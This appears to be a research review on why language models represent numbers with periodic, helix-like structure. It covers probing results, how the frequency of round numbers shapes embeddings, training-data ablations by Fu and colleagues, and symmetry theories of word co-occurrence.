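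FoNE has one circle per digit, but they are smooth circles, not digit circles. Adding 1 to 19 moves the angle on the circle of period 100 from 68.4 to 72 degrees, so the carry needs no separate rule. The digits are still easy to recover. For 17, the circle of period 10 gives a units digit of 7, which accounts for 25.2 of the 61.2 degrees on the circle of period 100. The remaining 36 degrees correspond to a tens digit of 1. After this subtraction, the possible tens digits are 36 degrees apart, so the method doesn't have to distinguish angles only 3.6 degrees apart. FoNE's success shows that such circles are useful for arithmetic, but not that pretrained models use them in the same way.

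### Numbers without numerals

If the periods belonged only to strings of digits, they should disappear when a number is written another way. Levy and Geva applied their probes, trained only on numerals, to the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy peaked at 68.6% in layer 14. The probes therefore detect something that numerals and number words share. However, English number words are largely decimal too, since "twenty-two" names a tens digit and a units digit. French would be a harder test because its word for 97 literally means "four twenties and seventeen".

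The periods could also reflect the digits that a model is about to write. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) examined Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, just before it answered three-digit additions. The digits showed no clear arrangement at layer 15 but formed a visible circle at layer 25. Because the circle appears so late, it may partly reflect how the model prepares its output.

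In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in Gemma 4 12B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. They gave the model additions and subtractions as text and as images. For each kind of problem, they found 22 directions in the residual stream that largely controlled the answer. They then separated out the nine directions that the output layer uses to tell the ten digits apart. Using only the other 13, they could still identify numbers left out of the analysis 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

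When two answers began with the same digit, swapping their values along these 13 directions left the first digit unchanged and produced the intended second digit in 77.6% of cases. Gemma therefore represents more of the number than the digit it is about to write.

But most of this representation does not seem periodic. The 11 most wave-like directions recovered only 23% of the effect on Gemma's answers, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. Tokens may partly explain the difference. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that a model with single-digit tokens only has to work out the next digit, while a model with multi-digit tokens may need the whole answer at once. Gemma and Llama differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the tokens.

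Months are more clearly separate from written digits, since a word like "August" contains none, and they repeat every 12 steps. Yet Feucht and colleagues found circles of period 2, 5 and 10 when they applied probes trained on ordinary addition to Llama 3.1 8B's vectors for questions about months. They found the same periods for weekdays and hours, which repeat every 7 and 24 steps. In at least this model, periods that probably come from decimal notation have become part of a more general way of representing quantities.

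## What in ordinary text makes number representations periodic?

Language models could learn decimal periods from two features of ordinary text. People write round numbers such as 20 and 100 much more often than the numbers next to them, and the words around a number partly depend on its last digit. The difference in frequency is enough to produce peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the spectrum of a model's number embeddings. But models seem to need information from the surrounding text to separate numbers by their last digits.

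### Round numbers are more common

*Cross-Linguistic Regularities in the Frequency of Number Words* (Dehaene and Mehler, 1992) found that number words in seven languages generally became less frequent as the numbers got larger, but with local peaks at numbers such as 10, 12, 15, 20, 50 and 100. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in the 100-million-word British National Corpus, where 100 occurs 14,819 times, 99 occurs 881 times and 101 occurs 429 times.

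The same pattern appears on the web. In *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira used a search engine in December 2004 to count the pages containing each number up to 100,000. The counts had regularly spaced peaks, and numbers ending in 0 were much more common than others. The number of pages fell roughly as n to the power −0.5 for powers of ten but as n to the power −1.3 for numbers that don't end in 0, so the relative gap widens as numbers grow.

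Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, used Google Books to estimate how much more common a number is if it is divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7 or 10. They studied the numbers from 1 to 99 in six languages and controlled for the general decline in frequency as numbers get larger. In English, the effect on log frequency was 1.13 for divisibility by 10, 0.40 for 5, 0.13 for 3 and 0.12 for 2, with no detectable effect for 7. The effects add up, so the estimate for 20 includes those for 2, 5 and 10.

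Like the marker for a final 0, extra mentions of multiples of 10 add equal power at all five periods in the table below. Extra mentions of multiples of 5 add power at periods 5 and 2½, and extra mentions of even numbers add power at period 2. The table gives the power that the English figures imply for log frequency, relative to period 10.

| Period | 10 | 5 | 3⅓ | 2½ | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
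| Relative power | 1 | 2.9 | 1 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

Divisibility by 3 would add a peak at period 3 with a relative power of only about 0.15.

The frequency peaks at multiples of 10 seem to come mainly from rounding. Pajot and colleagues first modeled people as building numbers by adding and multiplying smaller ones. This model explained 83% of the variance in log frequency but missed these peaks. When they allowed for speakers sometimes rounding to a nearby multiple of 10, the model explained 96%. They also found that, after normalization, numbers ending in 0 or 5 were about 1.5 times as common after "about" as after "exactly". The last digit therefore affects which words people put before a number as well as how often they use it.

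Being a multiple of 5 may have less effect on how common a number is when the number is larger. Woodin and colleagues analyzed numbers from 1 to a million and found that multiples of 5 that aren't round in any other way, such as 765, were hardly more common than other numbers of similar size.

Training data for language models has similar regularities. Fu and colleagues counted numbers in training text directly and found peaks in the counts. This is better evidence than the finding in *Benford's Curse* (2025) that digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte training corpus, closely follow Benford's law. Under that law, small leading digits are more common than large ones. Because the law concerns first digits, it can't explain a peak at period 10.

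### How frequency reaches the embeddings

A language model has to predict common tokens more often than rare ones, so their rows in the final matrix, called output vectors, must give them high scores on average. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, derive the approximate formula

log(average probability of token w) ≈ E(w) · h − constant

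where E(w) is the token's output vector and h is the average final residual stream. In other words, a token's log probability is roughly its position along one direction that all tokens share.

Linear regression recovered log probabilities from the vectors with an adjusted R² of 0.89 in GPT-2. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for reading tokens and scoring outputs, so its embeddings contain this information too. GPT-J has separate vectors for the two purposes, and the adjusted R² was 0.88 for its output vectors and 0.66 for its embeddings. Moving a token's output vector along the direction changed how often the model predicted that token by a factor of up to 20.

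If the log frequencies of numbers have a peak at period 10, positions along this direction will have one too. Cho and colleagues studied the whole vocabulary, not numbers in particular, so applying their result to numbers is an inference. If it holds, it would help explain why Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined that was trained on ordinary text. These included transformers, LSTMs, several newer recurrent networks, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that compute one vector for each word from the words that occur near it.

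How often numbers appear in text doesn't by itself explain the peaks in pretrained models. Extra mentions of multiples of 2, 5 and 10 would always produce equal power at periods 10 and 3⅓, but the strongest peaks in GPT-2-XL's embeddings include 10 and not 3⅓.

A number's last digit is also hard to predict from its frequency. In the British National Corpus, 3 occurs 98,035 times, more than six times as often as 100, so no frequency cutoff could separate the numbers ending in 0 from the rest. Telling 43 from 47 by frequency would be even harder, since neither is round.

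### Peaks without separable digits

Fu and colleagues tested how much different networks learn beyond frequency. They trained networks of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, using Llama 3's tokeniser for all of them. They then probed the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 for remainders mod T.

Their 100-point scale is Cohen's kappa, expressed as a percentage, which corrects accuracy for guessing. With T equally common remainders,

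κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

An accuracy of 55% gives a κ of only 10 for mod 2, where guessing is right half the time, but 50 for mod 10.

| Source of the vectors | κ, mod 2 | κ, mod 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Frequency counts alone | Near 0 | Near 0 |

Gated DeltaNet is a newer recurrent network, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it. All four sources have clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, but only the first two have separable residue classes.

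This fits the theorem of Fu and colleagues that the power at period T and its fractions depends only on how far apart the class averages are. To state it exactly, let e(n) be the embedding of n, for the N numbers from 0 to N − 1, where N is a multiple of T. Let μ(r) be the average embedding of the numbers with remainder r, and μ the average of all the embeddings. Let Φ be the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, ..., (T − 1)/T. Then

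Φ/N = the average of |μ(r) − μ|² over the T remainders

The power at the remaining frequencies gives the total amount of spread within the classes, but not its direction.

Their example of numbers arranged on a line has the formula

e(n) = Ar + Bm

Here r is the remainder when n is divided by T, and m is the number of complete blocks of T in n. For example, if T = 5, then n = 17 has r = 2 and m = 3. The table uses A = 1 and compares two values of B.

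| n | r | m | e(n) with B = 0.1 | e(n) with B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 2.1 | 12 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 17 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 32 |
| 18 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 | 33 |

Suppose the numbers from 0 to 24 are classified by their remainder after division by 5. With B = 0.1, the numbers with remainder 2 all lie between 2 and 2.4, and those with remainder 3 lie between 3 and 3.4, so a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly. With B = 10, every class stretches along almost the whole line, and 7 is much closer to 8 than to 17. A linear classifier can assign each remainder at most one interval of the line, so it gets at most 9 of the 25 numbers right, a κ of 20. For the numbers from 0 to 999 with T = 10, the same arrangement limits accuracy to 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

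The power is the same for both values of B. Changing B moves all five class averages by the same amount, so they still differ from the overall average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The squares of these differences average 2, so Φ = 25 × 2 = 50. But the average squared distance within a class, 2B², rises from 0.02 to 200.

Fu and colleagues also state that no linear probe can beat chance if Φ is zero. This is true of the logistic regression they used, because with equal class averages its best fit gives every class the same score, but it isn't true of every linear boundary. Suppose the embeddings of 0, 2, 4 and 6 are −3, 1, 1 and 1, and those of 1, 3, 5 and 7 are all 0. The even and odd embeddings have the same average, so there is no power at period 2, yet a boundary at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight numbers correctly. Perfect separation requires some power, since a boundary that separates two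 classes also separates their averages.

In the LSTM, the variance within classes was 8,569 times as large in the widest direction as in the narrowest. Fu and colleagues attribute the overlap between classes to this unevenness. Unevenness can't be the whole reason, because the spread on an ideal helix is also very uneven but causes no overlap.

### Changing the training text

Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on several altered versions of the data to find out which information in text makes the digits separable. The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 hardly changed, but the probe scores varied widely.

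| Change to the training data | κ, mod 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in view | 77.2 |
| At most 64 tokens in view | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers in view | 53.0 |
| At most eight tokens in view | 51.7 |
| At most four tokens in view | 47.4 |
| Only one number in view | 45.0 |
| At most two tokens in view | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled by frequency | About 0 |

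The last version replaced every number in the text with a random one, drawn according to how often each number occurs overall. The number 100, for example, stayed as common as before but could appear anywhere a number could. This removed all information except frequency, and the score fell to chance while the peaks remained. This result is the clearest evidence that frequency is enough for the peaks but not for separable digits.

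Swapping numbers between texts preserves more. The swap keeps all the words in place and replaces each text's numbers with a run of numbers from other texts, in their original order. A list that counts up in tens could survive this, but the numbers no longer have any connection with the words around them. The score of 28.8 therefore reflects what the model can learn from sequences of numbers alone, including sequences made up of the parts of a single number above 999.

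The experiment with one number in view tests the opposite case. It leaves the text unchanged but divides it halfway between each number and the next, and prevents the model from using information across these divisions. The model can connect a number with nearby words but not with other numbers. It scored 45.0 for mod 10 and 85.9 for mod 2, so words seem to be more informative than number sequences, although neither alone is enough to reach 85.4 for mod 10.

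Allowing more numbers raised the score from 45.0 to 77.2, which Fu and colleagues take as evidence that relations between numbers also matter. They are probably right, but the divisions also limit how many words the model can use, so some of the improvement may come from the extra words.

The model scored 40.6 even when it could use only two tokens at a time, so much of the information must lie in the token directly before or after a number. Likely sources include English ordinals (21st, 22nd, 23rd, 24th), prices ending in 99, and words such as "about" before round numbers. The experiments don't show how much each contributes.

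Two older methods, trained on the same text, did worse than the transformer that was given one number at a time, even though both could use pairs of nearby numbers. PPMI, which records how much more often two words occur near each other than expected by chance, scored 27.1 for mod 10. Word2vec, which learns vectors that help predict nearby words, scored 29.3. So the learning method matters as well as the information in the text.

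When Fu and colleagues further trained the original model and the one with resampled numbers on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the original learned much faster. Separable digits may have helped, but resampling had also kept the other model from learning anything else about how people use numbers.

If models learned frequency first, the peaks should appear before the digits became separable. Two studies give reason to expect this order. Cho and colleagues found that output vectors reflect token frequency very early in training. Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, found that when networks start with very small weights, their embeddings first reflect how each token relates to the answer by itself, and only later how it does so in combination with other tokens. On an addition task, the number embeddings first formed a smooth line and later separated odd numbers from even ones.

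The transformer trained on ordinary text did not show such stages. Its power at periods 2, 5 and 10 rose gradually, along with the accuracy of its probes.

### The effects of architecture and optimizer

Fu and colleagues also kept the text fixed and changed the network or the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. They compared AdamW, a standard optimizer, with Muon, a newer one. The table gives the scores for mod 10.

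| Network | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | Near 0 |

Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, both recent recurrent networks, learn separable digits, so a model can do this without a transformer's form of attention. Recurrence alone therefore doesn't explain why the LSTM fails. Excessive depth doesn't explain it either, since an LSTM with 4 layers did no better than one with 12.

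Fu and colleagues raised the LSTM's score to 85 for mod 2 and 39 for mod 10 by giving it residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, as in a transformer. The variance within classes also became less uneven, with the ratio between the widest and narrowest directions falling from 8,569 to 1,048. This is the most informative of the architecture comparisons because the two LSTMs differ only in whether they have residual connections. These connections may help because they give information in the embeddings a direct path to the output and the training signal a direct path back.

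Residual connections don't close the whole gap, as the transformer scored 72.1 with AdamW. But the LSTM also had fewer parameters outside its embeddings (101 million, compared with the transformer's 189 million) and lacked the transformer's normalization layers.

The effect of the optimizer is less clear. AdamW chooses a separate step size for each weight, while Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole, making the update about equally large in every direction it affects. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Muon learned rare facts better than Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based. Numbers such as 673 are rarer than round ones, so the same advantage might help a model learn their digits.

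Nobody has tested this explanation on numbers, and Mamba-2 does not fit it, since it did slightly better with AdamW than with Muon. Even in the Muon runs, Fu and colleagues trained the embeddings with AdamW, so Muon could affect the number embeddings only indirectly, through the other weights.

### Which remainders models learn

Some remainders are much easier to learn from text than others. The transformer trained with Muon on the original text scored 96.1 for mod 2, 85.4 for mod 10, 63.5 for mod 5 and 34.9 for mod 4. Its scores for mod 3, 7 and 9 were near chance. A number's last digit determines its remainder mod 2 and mod 5, and its last two digits determine its remainder mod 4. Its remainder mod 3, 7 or 9 depends on all its digits.

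The probe was right 87% of the time for mod 10 but only 71% of the time for mod 5, even though the last digit determines the remainder mod 5. This is probably because a linear probe for mod 5 has to put numbers ending in 2 and 7, for example, into one region with flat boundaries. On a circle of period 10, these digits are at opposite points. The lines joining all five such pairs cross at the center, so no linear probe could separate the pairs from that circle alone. The probe needs a component of period 5, in which 2 and 7 coincide. The embeddings therefore seem to distinguish the ten digits more clearly than they group them into these pairs.

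Larger models learn more remainders. For mod 3, the scores were 34 for Llama 3.2 1B, 74 for Llama 3.2 3B and nearly 100 for Llama 3 8B. Of the eight pretrained models that Fu and colleagues tested, only DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest, did well on mod 7. The small transformer's near-chance scores therefore probably result from its size and limited training rather than a lack of information in text.

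It makes sense that models learn mod 3 before mod 7. Pajot and colleagues found that multiples of 3, but not of 7, are slightly more common than we would otherwise expect. That small difference in frequency couldn't make the remainders separable by itself, but habits such as counting eggs in dozens and dividing days into 24 hours also put multiples of 3 in distinctive contexts.

Linear probes can't distinguish a circle from unordered categories, so these scores don't explain why a model would place 8 between 7 and 9. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) traces this kind of order to text in which how often two words occur together depends only on the distance between the things they name.

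## Can symmetric text statistics explain a concept that is only partly cyclic?

Symmetric text statistics can in principle explain such a concept, but nobody seems to have made the measurement that would settle the question for numbers. Karkada and colleagues showed that if two words' tendency to occur together depends only on the distance between the things they name, the words' vectors consist of waves. This explains why months form a circle, and it could explain much of the slow, growing part of number representations. It explains the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 only if numbers with related last digits also tend to occur together. Some of the power in those peaks probably comes from round numbers being special, which is close to the opposite of a symmetry.

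### From word counts to vectors

The theory starts from a table M with a row and a column for every word. The entry for words i and j is

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

P(i) is how common word i is, and P(i, j) is how often i and j occur near each other. If the two words occur independently, P(i, j) equals P(i)P(j) and the entry is 0. If they occur together twice as often as they would by chance, the entry is 0.67, which is close to the natural logarithm of 2. The entries lie between −2 and 2.

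Word2vec approximately finds vectors whose dot products match this table. A perfect match can need as many dimensions as there are words. With fewer dimensions, the best vectors use the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of values, one for each word, that is only scaled when multiplied by M, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Across all words, the values in each dimension of the learned vectors are one eigenvector times the square root of its eigenvalue.

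The symmetry assumption is that, within a family of words such as the months,

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × (a function of the distance between i and j)

The word frequencies then cancel in M, and the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are. For example, the entry for January and March equals the entry for June and August, even if people write about some months much more than others. The kernel is the rule that gives the entry for each distance.

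### Why a closed sequence gives circles

Let C(d) be the kernel for two months d steps apart. To see that waves are eigenvectors, take the row for month n, multiply each entry by cos(2πkm/12), where m is the other month, and add up the results:

Σ C(m − n) cos(2πkm/12) = λ cos(2πkn/12)

λ = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

The first sum runs over the twelve months and the second over the twelve possible steps. The result is the same wave multiplied by λ, which doesn't depend on n. This works because the months wrap around, so every row contains the same twelve values in shifted positions.

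The sine of the same frequency has the same λ, so the cosine and sine appear in the vectors with equal amplitude and together place the months on a circle of radius √(λ/6). Only k = 6 has no sine component, because its sine is zero at every month. This leaves a single cosine component that alternates in sign between neighboring months.

The kernel determines the size of each circle. Karkada and colleagues use an exponential decay, which describes the months well. Its eigenvalues fall as k increases, so the largest circle goes round once a year. The next circle, which goes round twice, bends the year into the saddle shape that researchers see when they plot months in three dimensions.

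### What changes when the sequence has two ends

Historical years and whole numbers don't wrap around. Karkada and colleagues class both as open-ended sequences, though they fitted kernels only to months and years. They place the sequence between x = −1 and x = 1 and assume that similarity decays as exp(−distance/σ), so a larger σ means a slower decay. In the limit of many closely spaced words, the components are still waves, with amplitude

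√(2σ/(1 + σ²k²))

where k now measures how fast the wave oscillates in x. The ends of the sequence determine which values of k are possible:

- For the sine waves, tan k = −σk.
- For the cosine waves, tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²), and each wave has its average subtracted.

In general, the solutions don't fit a whole number of cycles into the range. The table applies the formulas to 100 consecutive numbers, using σ = 1 as an example. With this value, similarity falls to 37% over 50 numbers.

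| Component | Cycles over the range | Period in steps | Amplitude | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (sine) | 0.65 | 155 | 0.63 | 45% |
| Second (cosine) | 1.05 | 96 | 0.41 | 20% |
| Third (sine) | 1.56 | 64 | 0.28 | 9% |
| Fourth (cosine) | 2.02 | 49 | 0.22 | 6% |

No two components have the same frequency or amplitude, so no pair forms a circle. Plotting one component against another gives an open curve, and the Wikipedia word vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 trace such curves.

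If σ is very large, the components approach waves of half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half cycles and so on. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived the same waves for a random walk. A nearly straight first component could therefore reflect a real magnitude direction, gradual drift, or text in which similarity fades slowly with distance.

The theory also explains how a linear probe can recover a position from vectors that contain no straight direction. If we cut a closed sequence open at x = ±1, a line is the sum

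x = (2/π) [sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − ...]

The first sine alone gives an R² of 0.61, the first five give 0.89 and the first ten give 0.94. Karkada and colleagues proved that the error shrinks at least roughly as fast as one over the number of components, as long as slower waves have larger amplitudes. The open-ended case is easier because its slowest wave makes less than one cycle. In the example above, the first component alone fits a line with an R² of 0.95, and adding the third raises it to 0.99. The proof covers only closed sequences, but linear probes on the vectors for 1900 to 2020 improved as predicted.

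The theory can't produce a line that extends forever. If the dot products equal the entries of M, the squared distance between two words is M(i, i) + M(j, j) − 2M(i, j), which can't exceed 8. In this theory, the growing part of a number representation is a mixture of slow waves that looks straight over a limited range.

### A circle without the months' own co-occurrences

The explanation so far relies on how often months occur with other months. Karkada and colleagues tested whether this is necessary by setting all the entries for pairs of months to zero. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The month vectors still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the original values of the deleted entries.

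The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, while "beach" does the reverse. Suppose that each seasonal word i has a favorite time of year t(i) and that its frequency at time t is

P(i) × [1 + g(t − t(i))]

where g is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

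P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × [1 + K(t(i) − t(j))]

where K depends only on the time between the two words' seasons. The symmetry then holds for all seasonal words, not just the months. The largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of such words, so deleting the 144 entries for the months hardly changes their eigenvectors. The limit on dimensions is essential here. With enough dimensions to match the table exactly, the vectors would reproduce the zeros and the circle would disappear.

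The months still came out in the right order in a much smaller table of the twelve months and only ten seasonal words, but not when the researchers replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", which are not seasonal.

Numbers could get their structure in the same indirect way. Two numbers that rarely appear together might still have similar vectors because both follow "about", or come before "th" or "percent". This would fit the experiment in which a transformer learned partly separable last digits with only one number in view at a time. If so, counting how often numbers appear together would capture only part of the relevant statistics.

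### Other symmetries

Storan and colleagues extended the theory from shifts to any finite group. They assume that

M(g·x, g·y) = M(x, y)

for every member g of the group and all words x and y, so moving both words in the same way leaves their entry unchanged. If the group can take any word to any other in exactly one way, the components of the word vectors are entries of the matrices in the group's irreducible representations. The group determines the possible shapes, and the text determines their sizes. For Z/12 this gives the circles of the months.

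The 24 major and minor chords have a more complicated group of transpositions and inversions, in which order matters. The theory predicts that the major chords lie on one circle and the minor chords on another of equal size in the same plane. For compact groups, sums over the group become integrals, but the result is otherwise the same. For points on a sphere, such as stars, a related theorem predicts spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sines and cosines.

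These theorems apply to last digits but not to whole numbers under addition. If last-digit statistics had the symmetry of Z/10, the text would determine only the amplitudes of the five periodic components that Z/10 allows.

Du, He and Su (2026), in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, reached a similar conclusion from next-token prediction instead of co-occurrence. They replaced the language model with a simplified one in which the output vectors of the tokens and the final vectors of the contexts can vary freely, subject only to a limit on the total squared length of each set. They then minimized the usual training loss over these vectors.

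In an example from Du and colleagues, the text "A project starts on Monday and finishes on" continues with Tuesday half the time, Wednesday 30% of the time and Thursday 20%. If the project starts on Tuesday, these probabilities move one day later, and so on through the week. They proved that in the best solution, the dot product of two weekdays' output vectors depends only on the number of days between them, so the table of dot products is circulant.

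The main step is to average the model's logits over all seven shifts. The loss is convex, so averaging can't increase it, and the averaged logits don't require longer vectors. If the original logits weren't already symmetric, the averaged version would either have a lower loss or achieve the same loss with shorter vectors. A lower loss would mean that the original solution wasn't the best one, while shorter vectors would contradict the proof's assumption that every best solution uses the full length allowed.

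Another theorem assumes symmetry under all possible permutations instead of shifts. Suppose a set of colors is interchangeable, so that every context where red is more likely than blue has a matching context where blue is more likely than red. The best output vectors then form a simplex, in which all vectors have the same length and the angle between every pair is the same. For ten digits, that angle would be about 96 degrees.

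In a simplex, the digits are unordered categories. According to these theorems, whether the digits form a simplex or a circle depends on the text. Digits are nearly interchangeable in serial numbers, but in numbered lists and page ranges some differences between digits are more common than others. Ordinary text contains both kinds of numbers, and the theorems don't establish which has more influence.

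Both theorems also require all the tokens in the set to be equally common, because every context comes with all its shifted or permuted versions. Weekdays may be close to equally common, but numbers clearly aren't.

### An illustrative kernel for numbers

A smoothly decaying kernel can't explain the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, because it always gives faster waves smaller amplitudes. In the example with 100 numbers and σ = 1, the wave closest to period 10 is the 20th component. Its amplitude is about one fourteenth of the first component's and falls between the amplitudes of its neighbors on a smooth downward curve.

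The kernel needs a repeating part to produce a peak. The table below illustrates this with two invented kernels, giving the Fourier power of each for the numbers 0 to 99. The first kernel is exp(−d/50), where d is the difference between two numbers. The second adds 0.05 for every pair with the same last digit, so such pairs occur together roughly 5% more often than the smooth decay predicts.

The third kernel adds a bonus that depends on the distance between the numbers' last digits, measured around a circle of ten digits. The bonus is 0.065 for the same digit, 0.025 for digits five apart, 0.015 for digits one, two or four apart, and zero for digits three apart.

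| Period | Smooth decay | Bonus for the same digit | Graded bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 11.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 9.1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 3⅓ | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| 2½ | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

A bonus of only 5% produces clear peaks because it applies to about one pair in ten across the whole range. But it adds the same power at all five periods, including 3⅓, which is not among the strongest periods in GPT-2-XL. The graded bonus gives strong peaks at 10, 5, 2½ and 2 and a weak one at 3⅓, much like GPT-2-XL. That match is by design, so it isn't evidence that text has such a kernel.

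All three kernels depend only on the difference between two numbers, as in an ideal helix with its translation symmetry, and none of them repeats exactly. Text statistics could therefore produce a partly cyclic representation without numbers forming a cycle. Two parts would be enough, one that fades with distance and one that depends on last digits.

### The missing measurement

No one seems to have published a measurement of how M varies with the difference between two numbers. The closest is by Rinaldi and Marelli (2020), in *The use of number words in natural language obeys Weber's law*. They counted how often each pair of number words from "two" to "twenty" appeared in the same sentence, in 2.8 billion words of English. The counts tended to fall as the difference grew, but the correlation was only −0.26. They didn't adjust the counts for how common each word is. Even with that adjustment,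 the data could hardly reveal a decimal period, because only nine of the 171 pairs differ by ten.

Rinaldi and Marelli mainly studied word2vec vectors. The distance between two number words' vectors correlated with their numerical difference at 0.76, and at 0.74 after they controlled for the sentence counts. So, as with the months, most of the order seems to come from the other words around the numbers.

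Rinaldi and Marelli also argue that the use of number words depends on ratios, so that "two" and "four" differ in use about as much as "four" and "eight". Measures taken from the vectors explained 80% of the variance in the ratios. But word frequencies alone explained 77%, and the two together explained only 85%, so the evidence for ratios is weaker than it first appears.

If they are right, the smooth part of the kernel is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying both numbers by the same factor would leave it unchanged, while adding the same amount to both would not. Multiplication can, however, change the part that depends on last digits. Doubling 12 and 17, for example, gives 24 and 34, which have the same ratio but now share a last digit. A kernel that combined the two parts would not be exactly symmetric under either multiplication or addition, so we wouldn't expect it to produce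 a perfect helix.

Some evidence suggests that text links numbers by their last digits. PPMI divides out word frequency in nearly the same way as M, and Fu and colleagues found that its vectors had clear peaks and separated last digits to some extent. These results don't show that the link depends only on the difference between digits. The link could also come from round numbers occurring with other round numbers, as in "20 or 30".

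The vectors of larger models are poor evidence about text statistics, because they also reflect how the model splits numbers into tokens. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that text embedding models often give more similar vectors to numbers that share digits than to numbers close in value. In Gemma 2 2B, the years 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar vectors, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the model's single-digit tokens.

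### Symmetry or special numbers?

The theory has trouble explaining why the peaks survived when Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one drawn by frequency. In such a text, every number has the same relation to every other word once we divide out how common each number is. All numbers would then have the same row in M, so the theory would give them all the same vector, with no peaks.

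The conflict probably arises because a language model has to learn more than M contains. It must predict how common each number is, and its output vectors carry that information. Rare numbers also get fewer updates during training. Even PPMI may not remove frequency completely, because its estimates for rare numbers are noisier, being based on few examples. Computing PPMI on the resampled text would test this, since any peaks that remained couldn't come from real associations between words.

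Peaks that come from frequency don't reflect a translation symmetry. The symmetry assumption is that no position in the sequence is special, whereas frequency singles out 10, 20 and 100. The spectrum can't tell these cases apart. If G(i, j) is the dot product of the vectors for i and j, the power at period T is

(1/N) Σ G(i, j) cos(2π(i − j)/T)

so it depends only on the total of G over all pairs with the same difference. Compare a single component that is 9 for multiples of ten and −1 for all other numbers with a symmetric kernel that is 9 for pairs with the same last digit and −1 for other pairs.

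| Pair | Marker for round numbers | Symmetric kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 81 | 9 |
| 23 and 33 | 1 | 9 |
| Average over pairs ten apart | 9 | 9 |
| 20 and 23 | −9 | −1 |
| 24 and 27 | 1 | −1 |
| Average over pairs three apart | −1 | −1 |

The averages agree for every difference, so the two spectra are identical. But the marker gives 23 and 33 no more in common than 24 and 27.

Trained models probably contain both kinds of structure. Special numbers best explain the peaks that remain after resampling, while ordinary text also makes the digits separable. Separable digits are not necessarily symmetric, because they could be distinct without depending on one another in the same way all round the circle. Years have a milder version of this problem, since Wikipedia's heavy coverage of the world wars puts kinks in the otherwise smooth curve of the years' vectors.

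Storan and colleagues use a test that could distinguish between the two explanations. They average all the entries of M that a symmetry would make equal and measure how much of the variance these averages explain. The averages would explain all of the variance for the symmetric kernel in the table, but only 11% for the marker.

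## How close do measured representations come to exact symmetry?

Some measured representations come fairly close to exact symmetry. Averages that assume a perfect cycle explain 87% of the variance in how often months occur together in text. An ideal helix explains 69% of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B's vectors for the number of characters in a line. The remaining variance could be noise or a real departure from symmetry. A single score rarely shows which, so separate tests are needed.

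### Five kinds of departure

The table lists five ways in which a sequence can depart from an exact cycle, using a cycle of ten as the example.

| Departure | Test | Result if the departure is present |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence never returns to its start | Apply the shift map ten times | Points end up somewhere new |
| The sequence has ends | Compare errors near the ends with errors in the middle | Errors are larger near the ends |
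| The radius or step changes with size | Compare the distance from n to n + 1 for small and large n | Distances change gradually |
| Particular numbers are special | Compare each pair with the average of all pairs that have the same difference | The same few numbers have large errors in every sample |
| The points are noisy | Repeat the measurement with new text or prompts | Errors vary from sample to sample |

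A representation can depart from exact symmetry in several ways at once. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J, the vectors for whole numbers never return to their starting point as the numbers increase, and also jump at 100.

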